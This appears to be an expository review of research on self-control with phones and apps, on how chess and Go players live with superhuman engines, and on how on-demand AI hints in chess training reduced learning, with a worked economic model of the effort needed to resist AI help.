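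Allcott and colleagues call the 31 percent a share of social media use, but the six apps include YouTube and web browsers, so an hour spent reading a newspaper in a browser counts as social media use. A limit also shows only what a person wanted beforehand, which is half of the test for a self-control problem.

The survey answers record what people thought of their phone use afterwards. Asked about the previous three weeks, 42 percent said they had used their phones the right amount, and almost nobody said too little. The rest said too much, and on average wished they had used them 34 percent less. Averaged across the whole group, that is a reduction of about a fifth. This is closer to the 16 percent that the economists measured than to the 31 percent they projected, though the comparison is rough because the survey answers cover all phone use.

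Without any self-control problem, the average participant would still spend the other two thirds of that time, about 105 minutes a day, in the six apps. By this measure, people spend most of their time in these apps as they would have planned to. That time may still not be worth much to them. Participants gave up 39 percent of their use for $2.50 an hour, so they can't have valued those hours highly. The model also leaves out the influence users have on one another, so it doesn't show whether people would use the apps as much if others didn't.

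### How many people have a problem

Participants differ widely around the average of 48 minutes a day. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants (26 percent in their earlier paper) and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They conclude that tools people can choose for themselves are likely to suit this problem better than broad, uniform rules.

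The brief also says that many people are addicted to social media, while Anderson and Wood found that very few Instagram users were at clinical risk. These claims can both be true because they use different definitions of addiction. Economists use the word for any combination of habit and self-control problems, so a woman who regularly scrolls for fifteen minutes longer than she planned could qualify. A clinician would want to know what harm the scrolling was doing her before diagnosing an addiction.

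Questionnaires make this difference hard to see. Allcott et al. adapted sixteen questions from two established scales, one for phones and one for Facebook. They found that 84 percent of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41 percent had at least one sign of severe addiction. But one of the moderate signs is checking the phone immediately on waking, which over 70 percent did. People who use their phones as alarm clocks can hardly avoid it. A count of people with at least one sign would therefore include most phone owners, which is the problem Gunschera et al. warned about.

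People also misjudge how much they use their devices. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, cite research in which people underestimated how often they visited Facebook but overestimated how long they spent there. People who misjudge their use may judge themselves too kindly or, like Anderson and Wood's participants, too harshly.

People's complaints still have some value as evidence. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people who scored higher on the addiction questions tended to set tighter limits. The payment and the limits improved their later survey answers two to three times as much as those of people with lower scores. So even if the scales are a poor guide to how many people are ill, they seem to identify people who want to cut down and benefit from doing so.

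*Designing to Support Sense of Agency for Time Spent on Digital Interfaces* (Lukoff, 2022) cites a study in which 142 people reconstructed their day and reported the temptations they had tried to resist. They gave in to 76 percent of temptations to use media, compared with 30 percent for smoking and 26 percent for eating. If this is right, the study of desires in general, in which people gave in about one time in six, is a poor guide to phones. But the 76 percent figure relies on memory, covers television as well as phones, and counts occasions rather than time. If Omar gave in to his video app on three evenings out of four but usually stopped after ten minutes, he would lose less than an hour a week. People may therefore often fail when they try to resist and still spend most of their time online as they intended.

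### Taking the app away

In other experiments, researchers paid people to leave a platform altogether. Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists published the best-known one in 2020. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, they recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Among the 61 percent who would do it for less than $102, the economists paid a random group to deactivate, and about 90 percent complied.

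Facebook use fell by about an hour a day. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues report a small improvement of 0.09 standard deviations on an index of well-being, enough to move a person from the middle of a group of 100 past about four of the others. Several weeks after the payments ended, people who had deactivated were still using the Facebook app about 22 percent less than those who hadn't.

Allcott and colleagues ran a much larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election, with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. They compared people who stayed off the platform for six weeks with people who stayed off for only one. The extra five weeks improved emotional state by about 0.05 standard deviations. The phone experiment produced similar results. The payment raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and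 had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. The limits raised well-being by 0.04, which could have been chance.

In a trial reported in 2025, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and people could go online on a computer. On average, the block improved mental health, well-being and performance on a test of sustained attention. The researchers also reported that 91 percent of participants improved on at least one of the three, but about 88 percent would do so by chance if each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The comparison with the group that had not yet started the block is better evidence of its effect.

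Only about a quarter of people had the block switched on for at least ten of the fourteen days, a result that tells us more about self-management. The contrast with Facebook probably has several causes, but one is that the block took away much more. People who deactivate Facebook still have maps, train times and their bank, while those who block mobile internet lose all of these whenever they are away from a computer. They therefore have good reasons to switch the block off that have nothing to do with temptation.

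These experiments show that many people can stay away from a platform for weeks, and most feel no worse while some feel a little better. They are weaker evidence about what people can do on their own, because in the Facebook experiments the researchers set the rule and the dates and paid people for complying.

### Do self-imposed limits last?

People who want to limit their own use have many tools to choose from. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 367 apps and browser extensions found in the Google, Apple and Chrome stores in August 2018. Of these, 74 percent blocked or removed distractions, for example by shutting people out of chosen sites or hiding Facebook's newsfeed. Smaller shares tracked people's use (38 percent), reminded them of their goals (35 percent), or rewarded and punished them (22 percent), with punishments that included an electric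 shock.

Only 14 percent of the tools made the block itself harder to undo. Focusly, a Chrome extension, made people type a sequence of 46 arrow keys correctly before they could open a blocked site. As far as their descriptions showed, people could just turn off most of the other tools. Lyngs and colleagues catalogued features but didn't test whether the tools worked, and many more tools have appeared since.

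Kovacs and colleagues studied people who had such a choice every day as users of HabitLab, a browser extension for spending less time on sites they pick themselves. One easy setting shows a timer at the top of the page, a medium one hides the newsfeed until the user asks for it, and a hard one closes the page after a countdown. The researchers first tested whether the harder settings worked. They varied the settings at random across Facebook visits by nearly 15,000 users. The median visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one.

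Users nevertheless moved away from the settings that worked. When they installed HabitLab, most wanted some kind of intervention. After that, a prompt occasionally appeared when they arrived at a site, and they chose a setting for that visit. Kovacs and colleagues found that, of the 1,240 people who made at least 200 such choices, 73 percent were choosing no intervention by the 200th.

The researchers then let people choose when the prompt would next appear. People could put it off for an hour, a day or a week, but they most often chose to see it again on their next visit. The most common combination was no intervention now and the same prompt next time. People who had settled into choosing no intervention rarely went back to a harder option, but they still chose to keep seeing the prompt.

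Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this lets people enjoy a lapse without feeling that they have given up, like a dieter who promises to start again tomorrow. They also consider other explanations. Some users may have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline and stopped caring once it had passed, but those people could have postponed the question for a week, and many chose not to. Users may also have found the prompt itself useful as a reminder, but visits were no shorter when it appeared.

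The 73 percent probably overstates how often people give up. People who succeeded in visiting Facebook less would have taken longer to make 200 choices, and some might never have made that many, so those who did were more likely to be people the tool wasn't helping. The figure also leaves out people who removed HabitLab altogether.

Even so, HabitLab's results differ sharply from Phone Dashboard's, where 78 percent of people still had a working limit at the end of twelve weeks. The two groups differed in many ways, and the Phone Dashboard users earned $25 for keeping the app installed and finishing the surveys, though not for setting limits. But the tools also differed in when people chose their settings. HabitLab users chose as they arrived at the site, when they were already tempted, whereas Phone Dashboard users who wanted a looser limit had to set it a day ahead, when present bias has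 much less effect. If this timing explains even part of the difference, how much self-control a person appears to have could depend on which tool they use.

### Too weak or too strict

The built-in tools on most phones have the same weakness as HabitLab. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing generally let people override a limit immediately, for example by tapping "Ignore Limit". People who hoped the limit would spare them a decision in the moment have to decide anyway, so it stops only those who had forgotten about it or were barely tempted to continue.

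Making limits stricter creates a different problem. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) describe in *SwitchTube* how blocking software that can't be bypassed can frustrate people until they stop using it. People set limits without knowing everything they will need an app for. If someone has blocked YouTube until Friday and gets a flat tyre on Wednesday, she can't watch a repair video any more than the clips she wanted to avoid. After this happens once or twice, she may remove the tool and lose its protection from the clips too. People therefore need to predict their needs more accurately when they set strict limits than when they set weak ones, which do little harm if they are wrong but also little good.

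A delay is a middle option between the two. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues explain why a short wait might help without blocking anything. Suppose Omar reaches his limit at eleven and can get more time only after waiting twenty minutes. The pleasure is now in the future, so he discounts it as he discounts tomorrow's tiredness. In the earlier example with a pull of 6, the discounted pleasure is 4.2 and the discounted tiredness is 5.6, so he goes to bed. If he really needs the app, he can wait. The necessary delay depends on how quickly temptation fades. To find out, the economists randomly varied the delay from zero to twenty minutes, but the brief doesn't yet give the results.

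Another team tested a shorter delay in 2023. When people try to open an app they have selected in advance, the app one sec makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to open it. Over six weeks, 280 users backed out of 36 percent of their attempts. In the sixth week, they tried to open the apps 37 percent less often than in the first. These results are encouraging, but all 280 had chosen to use one sec, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers had developed the app. In a second experiment, the team found that offering people a way to back out mattered more than the wait. Some of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting a habit, which would help people who open apps without thinking more than it would help those who open them deliberately.

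SwitchTube changes what people see instead of how long they can watch. Lukoff and colleagues first surveyed 606 American YouTube users, who named 817 changes they wanted to make. Of these, 37 percent were about spending less time, and about half were about content, such as watching more educational videos or fewer meaningless ones.

The researchers then built an app for watching YouTube videos and tested it for three weeks with 46 people who wanted to change their use. For one week, participants used an Explore version, which was full of recommendations and played the next video automatically. For another week, they used a Focus version, which opened with a search bar and hid recommendations unless people turned them on. In the last week, they could switch between the two whenever they liked.

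After using the app, people rated how in control they had felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The median was 4.1 for Explore, 5.0 for Focus and 5.4 for the version with a switch, although the difference between the last two could have been due to chance. Ratings of satisfaction and of how well the app supported people's goals followed the same order. One participant learned from the Focus version that autoplay had been "a big reason for continual watching; far more than I ever knew."

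However, Focus didn't reduce the time people spent. They used it for a median of 145 minutes in the week, compared with 117 for Explore and 107 for the version with a switch. By the standard of a time limit, the Focus week was the worst of the three, but participants thought their time in Focus was better spent than their time in Explore.

The comparison makes Focus look somewhat better than it is. Lukoff and colleagues added the word "viral" to every search to make Explore distracting, so some of its low ratings may reflect bad search results. Neither version had YouTube's personalised recommendations, which are probably harder to resist. The researchers also didn't measure how long people spent on YouTube itself during those weeks.

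The switch worked even though people could bring the recommendations back with no effort. By the reasoning about locks, that should have made it useless. Lukoff and colleagues think it worked because people could start in Focus, and so didn't see the tempting videos before they had found what they came for. Many searched in Focus first and turned on Explore only when their video had finished. But they had the switch for only one week, and its effect may not last, since HabitLab's users began by choosing more help than they later wanted.

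## How have chess and Go players lived with engines they cannot beat?

*Game engines* are programs that play board games such as chess or Go. Engines that outplay people have a task advantage, whereas phones and social media have an influence advantage. Chess and Go players have lived with this task advantage long enough to leave a record.

### How large the gap is

An Elo rating is a number that goes up when a player wins and down when she loses, and it moves further when the result is a surprise. The difference between two ratings predicts how the players will share the points, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If the difference is D, the weaker player can expect:

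score per game = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

When the rating difference D is 800, 10^(D/400) is 100, so the weaker player can expect to score 1/101 per game, or about one point in a hundred games. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an essay on the strongest chess engine, uses a similar gap, comparing a rating of 3700 for Stockfish with Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882. It adds that Carlsen's one point would almost certainly come from two draws.

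The latest ratings are further apart. Carlsen leads the international federation's list for December 2026 with 2804, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026), and nobody else is above 2800. Pohl (2026), who tests engines, lists Stockfish 19 at 3905. Taken at face value, that gap of 1,101 points means Carlsen would score one point in roughly 570 games.

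The two numbers aren't on the same scale, though, because a rating only compares a player with others in the same pool, and engines are rated against other engines. Pohl chose 3905 himself as the fixed point for his list, and he calls his unit "Celo" to warn readers that it isn't human Elo. *When machines take over* (2025), by the sociologist Fabian Anicker, cites a different list that rated Stockfish at 3642 in April 2025. The gap is therefore uncertain by hundreds of points, but nobody doubts that engines are ahead. In November 2020, the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, despite starting two pawns down.

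Engines still misjudge a few positions that people find easy. The essay on Stockfish shows one in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through. A beginner can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as winning. Such positions are rare, and knowing about them would not help Ruth win a game on the train.

### From Deep Blue to engines that nobody can help

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to the IBM computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *Garry Kasparov: There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine* (Kasparov, 2017), he recalls that Deep Blue could look at 200 million positions a second while he managed two or three. The match was close because Deep Blue evaluated those positions crudely. Chess masters and programmers had hand-written its rules for evaluating positions, and the masters could pass on only the knowledge they could put into words. Anicker describes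 the engines of that time as strong in chaotic positions, where exact calculation decides the game, and weak in quiet ones that need a long-term plan.

Kasparov suspected that a human player had secretly helped the machine. He never proved it, but the suspicion was reasonable because a grandmaster's advice could still have improved a computer's play at the time. He soon began promoting "advanced chess", in which each side is a person working with a computer. For about twenty years, such a team could do better than an engine alone.

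*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same chess players in conventional tournaments, in tournaments for teams of humans and engines, and in tournaments between engines. It found that adopting AI made people's traditional competitive abilities obsolete.

The next change began with Go, which had too many possible moves for Deep Blue's methods. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. A year later, DeepMind adapted the program to chess as AlphaZero. DeepMind gave it the rules but no advice on how to judge a position, and it learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Leela Chess Zero, built on the same approach, overtook the best hand-written engine in 2019 while calculating about a thousandth as many moves per minute.

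Human help then stopped being useful. At the 2024 world championship, a former challenger for the title said that ten years earlier he would have been "absolutely not afraid" to take on a supercomputer with a laptop and his own knowledge, but that now he wasn't sure he would add anything to a supercomputer. Vincent Keymer, a top-20 player whom Anicker also cites, says that people can no longer correct an engine. They can still reject suggestions that don't suit their style or are too complicated to play well.

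### What players gained

Home chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one until about 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) treated this delay as a natural experiment. They followed about 20,000 players through more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000 and compared how performance changed in the two regions.

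Before 1977, Western and Soviet players showed no systematic difference. Western players then pulled ahead, and Soviet players caught up after 1989. Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points on average, which would lift a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 percent to about 51.6 percent. This effect is small, but the average includes every player who lived where the computers were on sale, whether or not they used one, so regular users probably gained more.

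Western Europe and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for evidence that the computers had caused the improvement. Early models always opened the same way with White, so people who practised against them usually took White. Western players improved more with White than with Black, although that difference could have been chance. It is more convincing that only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time improved, since there is no reason to expect a general rise in the standard of Western chess to be limited to those players.

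Players in countries with few chess events gained the most from access to computers, probably because they had the fewest people to practise with. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, and they took less advantage of their opponents' blunders than players without access did. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this weakness to practising against computers, which don't make the careless mistakes people make when tired or distracted, and so give players little experience of punishing them.

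The best evidence for Go comes from professionals. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a strong engine, estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move it rated best. A smaller difference meant a better human move.

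By this measure, the quality of play had barely changed in 66 years, and it rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to play new moves earlier in the game, meaning moves that produced a sequence nobody in the researchers' records had played before. The researchers estimate that before AlphaGo, these moves lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points compared with familiar ones, and that afterward the difference was less than 0.1.

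Memorising the engines' moves can't easily explain all of the professionals' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that human moves still improved when they left out the ones that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point almost every game had reached a position new to both players. Moves that answered an opponent's departure from the engine's line improved as well.

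These results don't prove that engines caused the improvement. All professionals learned about AlphaGo at the same time, so the study had no comparison group like the Soviet chess players, who went without engines for twelve years. An engine also graded the moves. But the timing of the improvement is hard to explain otherwise, and the chess study, which had a better comparison, also suggests that engines helped players improve.

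### Studying with something far stronger

Neither study recorded when players consulted an engine or how they decided to. Chess coaches often tell pupils to go through a finished game alone and write down where they think it went wrong before switching on the engine. The order matters because a player who has already seen the best move can't find out whether she would have found it. But this advice doesn't show what players do when an engine is easily available. The next section describes an experiment in chess clubs that tested learners who could ask for help whenever they liked.

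In INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI can improve human performance*, Gaessler and Piezunka recommend practising against both AI and people, which fits their finding about blunders. A player who trains only with a computer may not notice which skills she lacks, because she never gets to practise them against it.

Professionals are less free to go without engines. They prepare their openings, the first phase of the game, by memorising moves that an engine has checked, and a player who skips this work may walk into a trap. Anicker mentions a French grandmaster who was playing his favourite opening when his opponent sacrificed a piece on move 18, an idea that came from a computer.

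The memorised moves are good, but players often don't understand them. A commentator at the 2024 world championship called the gap between computer preparation and a player's own understanding "terrible", because the computer assistant is "far, far too strong for you". When the opponent plays something unexpected, the player has to continue from a position he can't explain. Players who prepare this way rely too much on the computer, even though its advice is correct, because they need to understand the positions they reach.

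Some grandmasters exploit this weakness by deliberately choosing a slightly inferior move early on, so that both players have to think for themselves. Anicker suggests that this explains other researchers' puzzling finding that elite players' moves had become a little less precise in recent years. If he is right, these players are accepting worse positions to limit how much engines matter in their games.

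### Who keeps engines out of the game

A player who relies too heavily on an engine while studying mainly harms herself, but a single hint at the right moment in a tournament can take a prize from someone else. Sam Kahn, an essayist who has played tournaments since the 1990s, writes in Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence* that cheating and accusations of cheating are rife in competitive chess.

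Some of the damage comes from the mere suspicion of cheating. During the 2006 world championship match, the opposing side complained that Vladimir Kramnik often went to the bathroom, where he might have been looking at a phone. Officials closed the players' private bathrooms, and Kramnik forfeited the next game by refusing to play. He still won the match, and nobody showed that he had cheated.

In September 2022, Carlsen lost to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, withdrew from the tournament and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted that he had cheated in online games when he was younger, but denied cheating in person. As Kahn notes, nobody produced physical evidence against him, and he sued Carlsen and others for $100 million. They settled in 2023. Niemann still competes near the top, and Sportal.bg reports that he is again rated above 2700 on the December 2026 rating list.

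The chess federation, FIDE, tries to stop players from using engines during games. Its rules forbid players to have an electronic device in the playing venue unless the arbiter allows it. A player found with one normally loses the game, and arbiters may search clothes and bags. In 2019, the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using his phone during a tournament in France, after a photograph showed him with it in a toilet cubicle. FIDE took away his title and banned him for six years. Organisers may also delay the live broadcast of the moves so that an accomplice outside can't follow the game and send advice in time.

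Websites rely on statistics to detect engine use, because they can't confiscate the device people are playing on. They check how often a player's moves match an engine's and whether the results are plausible for someone of that strength, and they can also look at how long each move took. These methods work best against people who copy move after move, and a strong player who consults an engine only once, at the critical moment, leaves much less evidence.

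Chess.com, the largest playing site, estimated in 2022 that fewer than 0.14 percent of its players ever cheat. The site benefits from a low figure, and it can't count cheats it fails to detect. But even if the true figure is several times higher, the great majority of players don't use an engine, though they could open one in another window. It is hard to tell how much of this is conscience, because players also know that the site checks their moves.

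Tournament chess therefore doesn't depend on each player's willpower to resist using an engine during a game. The ban works like the friend who keeps Omar's password, except that the player didn't ask for it and can't call it off. A cheat also doesn't necessarily have a self-control problem. He may have planned to cheat and feel pleased about it afterwards, in which case more willpower wouldn't stop him.

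When Ruth plays a friend on her phone, she chooses to play without help, and no arbiter checks that she does. Tournaments offer little evidence about how well people stick to such a decision, because organisers take care not to rely on players' self-restraint.

### How the engine became the judge

Commentators were starting to depend on engines while arbiters were keeping them away from players. Anicker studied about 271 hours of commentary on 11 world championship and qualifying events between 2013 and 2024. In 2013, the commentators worked without engines and said they wanted to offer "the human take". This was awkward because any viewer with an engine at home could see when the commentators were wrong.

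At the 2014 championship, the broadcasters found a compromise that became the standard. A bar beside the board shows which side the engine rates as better and by how much, but not which move it recommends. The broadcasters limited what the engine showed so that there would still be something to talk about, and commentators still have to work out why the bar has moved.

Anicker finds that chess commentators usually start from the engine's evaluation bar and quickly withdraw or soften an opinion that conflicts with it. When they praise a move the engine doesn't favour, they tend to qualify the praise, for example by calling the move good "practically speaking". Players now also receive an "accuracy" score, which measures how closely their moves follow the engine's. Chess once had rival schools with different ideas about good play, but Anicker says these have become basically irrelevant because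 every professional consults the same engines.

The commentators are mostly right to defer to the engine, because its evaluations are more accurate than theirs and a commentator who insisted on her own view would usually mislead the audience. But people can defer without any failure of self-control and still lose something they valued, which is Kahn's complaint about chess.

### Did engines spoil chess?

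Kahn wrote his essay in reply to a hopeful one by Francisco Toro. At tournaments in the 1990s and 2000s, he most liked the argument after each game, when players and onlookers debated what the players should have done. Stronger players' opinions carried more weight, but anyone could make a suggestion. After a hard-fought draw at a recent tournament, his opponent typed the moves into an engine while the two stood in line for a sandwich, and the game they had been proud of turned out to be full of blunders. Kahn concludes that "the fun has gone out of it."

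Stafford reaches the opposite verdict and takes the popularity of chess as a hopeful sign. He describes a large increase in younger players, especially girls, and bigger audiences for the world championship. He also cites a study by Strittmatter and colleagues, who measured how often players in 125 years of professional tournaments chose the move that Stockfish rates best. That share had been growing for generations, and it grew faster among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn with strong engines at home.

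The evidence that play has improved is stronger than the evidence that popularity has grown. Stafford gives no source for his claims of a boom, although Anicker also reports growing audiences, more tournaments and bigger prize funds. Engines contributed to the growth, because the evaluation bar lets beginners follow games that once only experts could have enjoyed. But online play, streaming and faster formats also helped, and nobody has separated these effects.

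Kahn could accept all of this, because he is writing about a particular pleasure, not the number of players. More people can play a game while some of its older players enjoy it less, and someone who took up chess last year can't miss the old arguments. Kahn's evidence is mostly his own experience, though, and he may be nostalgic for the years when he was new to tournaments. Neither he nor Stafford cites any measure of how much people enjoy chess.

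Kahn would also find it difficult to revive the post-game discussion he misses on his own. He can leave his phone in his pocket, but he needs an opponent and a few onlookers who would rather argue than look up the answer. Clubs could agree to keep engines off for half an hour after a game, much as tournaments keep them off during play.

Some players did give up. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an entity he could not defeat. He had built his life around being the best. The engine's strength mattered much less to Ruth because she never expected to be the best.

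### Why engines were easier to live with than phones

The designers of a chess engine try to make it play well, not to keep people using it. Stockfish is free and open-source, and it sends no notifications. If Ruth is tempted to consult it during a game, it is because she wants to win.

The same isn't true of everything built around the engines. Anicker says chess platforms have tried to hold a larger audience with faster games, live heart-rate monitors, and a booth where players can reveal their plans during a game. These features, like streaks and reminders, could keep Ruth up late.

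A chess game also has a beginning and an end, and everyone can agree in advance on what help is forbidden. Tournament players can hand over their phones for an afternoon because they don't need them to play, whereas Omar needs his for calls. Players have also been lucky that engines have not found a guaranteed way to win or draw that people could memorise, because that would have ruined the game.

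Finally, people want to watch other people play. Anicker points out that spectators care about the players because the players care about the result, and that human mistakes add to the drama. He doesn't expect this to protect people in every field. Patients want an accurate reading of a scan, whoever or whatever produces it, so markets may protect radiologists far less than chess audiences have protected Carlsen.

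## What happens when learners decide how often to ask for the answer?

Chess coaches tell pupils to look for their own mistakes before turning on the engine. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), a working paper by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, reports a 12-week experiment that tested what players do when they can ask for the engine's best move at any time. This is called *on-demand help*, as opposed to help given at times set by the system.

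According to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), the players were 216 chess-club members who had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They continued their usual coaching and also played training games at home on the researchers' app against an engine that matched their level. They could earn $10 for taking part and bonuses of up to $150.

Everyone got the same automatic alerts. The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, shows how they worked. When a player reached a critical position, the app told her that there was a best move to find, but not what it was. After she moved, it either confirmed that she had found the best move or showed her the one she had missed and explained it. One randomly chosen group also had a button they could press before moving to see the best move, the idea behind it, and a likely continuation.

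### Half the improvement

Players who had only the alerts improved by 64 percent over the 12 weeks, and players who also had the button improved by 30 percent. These figures, from Poulidis's INSEAD Knowledge article *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, describe the change in players' performance after training. The button group did substantially worse in tests without help. Neither the article nor the project's website gives the scale behind the percentages, so they can't be converted into rating points, but they are more useful for comparing the groups. By that measure, the button reduced players' improvement by more than half. The difference was still there when the researchers tested the players again some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

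In the first week, players pressed the button about five times a game. By the twelfth week, they pressed it 11 times a game, or once every three or four moves. The button helped them play better in training games, at least at first. But the other group kept improving and eventually caught up. By the end, its players were finding moves on their own that were as good as those the button group played with 11 answers a game.

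Players with the button improved less partly because they completed 24 percent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, that would have reduced a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent, which accounts for a little under half of the shortfall. The rest would have to come from what players did within each game. The researchers found that asking for the answer reduced learning in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach, and made little difference in very easy or hopelessly hard ones. This makes sense if people learn most from problems they can only just solve, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because the players chose when to ask.

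Chess players may be bad at choosing when to ask for AI feedback. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform and found that players were far more likely to seek AI feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on successes lowered their later performance, while feedback on failures raised it.

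### The players knew what the button was doing

Poulidis and his colleagues also interviewed players, who understood the problem well. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. Many players said that pressing the button made training feel less rewarding. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40 percent of the button group picked training with no tips, the most popular answer.

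At least some of these players seem to have had a self-control problem. They wanted to improve, knew that the button was holding them back, and pressed it more and more. Glessmer interprets the 40 percent as people who would rather not face the temptation again, which would make "no tips" a commitment device. This is plausible, but choosing no tips also turned off the automatic alerts, which some players may just have found annoying. The app also ranked players on a leaderboard partly by performance, so a teenager who pressed the button to move up may have done what he meant to do, even if it was bad for his chess.

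Beginners and advanced players both overused the button. It reduced learning less among more motivated players, but they still learned less than they would have without it. INSEAD Knowledge says the researchers judged motivation by how many hours a week people had spent on chess before the study. A weakness of this measure is that someone who plays ten hours a week elsewhere gets a lot of practice without the button, so she may lose less from having it in the app even if her self-control is no better.

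The button attracted players because it gave the right answer. It had almost no influence advantage, since nobody had designed it to be hard to resist and no firm earned money when players pressed it. If Ruth's chess program had a button like this, she might well press it more often when its moves were better. So a task advantage can create a self-control problem when a person wants two things from the same activity, such as winning this game and becoming a better player, and the technology can supply only one of them.

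The experiment had no randomly assigned group that trained without AI. It therefore shows the effect of adding a button for players who already get alerts, but not whether the button group would have been better off with no app. Glessmer reports that the researchers also compared both groups with players outside the study, who learned less than either group. This comparison is much weaker because people who joined the study may have been keener to improve, but it gives no sign that the button's harm outweighed the benefits of the rest of the app.

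### How an unused option can do harm

In the model of present bias, an option that Omar turns down does him no harm. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, assume instead that turning down an option takes effort, and that more tempting options take more effort. In their model, an AI assistant can therefore harm someone who never uses it.

In the model, a junior researcher who is not yet skilled picks one of two projects in each period. A short-term project pays 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long-term project pays more in the next period. She can do the project herself or hand it to an AI. The AI is more likely to succeed, but she becomes skilled only by doing the work herself. Once she is skilled, her projects always succeed, so she no longer needs the AI.

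Suppose she succeeds 40 percent of the time on her own and 80 percent of the time with AI. Let G be what the long-term reward is worth to her today, after discounting for the wait, and set it at 1.6. Her payoff from a choice is what she can expect to gain from the project, minus the effort of resisting something quicker:

effort = α × (best immediate payoff available − immediate payoff of her choice)²

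The number α (alpha) measures how hard she finds self-control, and here it is 1. The best immediate payoff available is 0.4 if there is no AI, 0.8 if there is, and 1 once she is skilled. This gives the following payoffs for each period:

| | Short-term, alone | Long-term, alone | Short-term, with AI | Long-term, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, no AI available | 0.40 | 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 | – | – |
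| Unskilled, AI available | 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24 | 0.64 − 0.64 = 0 | 0.80 | 1.28 − 0.64 = 0.64 |
| Skilled | 1 | 1.60 − 1 = 0.60 | – | – |

Without AI, she prefers the long-term project (0.48) to the short-term one (0.40). With AI available, working alone on either project becomes less attractive because she has to resist an immediate reward of 0.80. The long-term project loses more value because it offers no immediate reward, and it now ranks below the short-term one.

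Whether a learner uses the AI depends on her patience, which is measured by her discount factor. A discount factor of 0.7 means she values a payoff in the next period at 70 percent of the same payoff now. Fudenberg and Levine calculate an average value for each plan, giving the current period a weight of 1 minus the discount factor and the future the rest. If she works alone, she is skilled from the next period on and gets 1 in each period from then on. If she uses the AI, she gets 0.80 every period and stays unskilled.

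| Discount factor | No AI available | AI available, works alone | AI available, uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.844 | 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.772 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.948 | 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.924 | 0.80 |

At 0.7, she takes the shortcut, because 0.80 is more than 0.772. Her average value falls from 0.844 to 0.80, and she never learns the skill. Fudenberg and Levine call this discouragement.

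At 0.9, she doesn't use the AI, because her average value without it is 0.924, which is more than 0.80. But her average value was higher, at 0.948, before there was an AI to resist. She has also switched from the long-term project to the short-term one, which Fudenberg and Levine call reversal. She still becomes skilled, since in this version of the model she learns from either project if she does it herself. A better AI, one that succeeded nine times out of ten, would lower her average value slightly, to 0.915, even though she still wouldn't use it.

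The effort of self-control causes all of this harm. If α were zero, she would ignore the AI at either discount factor and lose nothing.

Both rows of the table keep G at 1.6 so that only her patience differs. The reward before discounting is therefore about 2.29 in the first row and 1.78 in the second. If the reward stayed at 2.29 while she became more patient, G would rise to about 2.06, and patience would no longer keep her from relying on the AI. Her best plan would be to have the AI do the long-term project in every period, for an average of 1.01 against 0.98 for working alone, and she would never learn to do the project herself.

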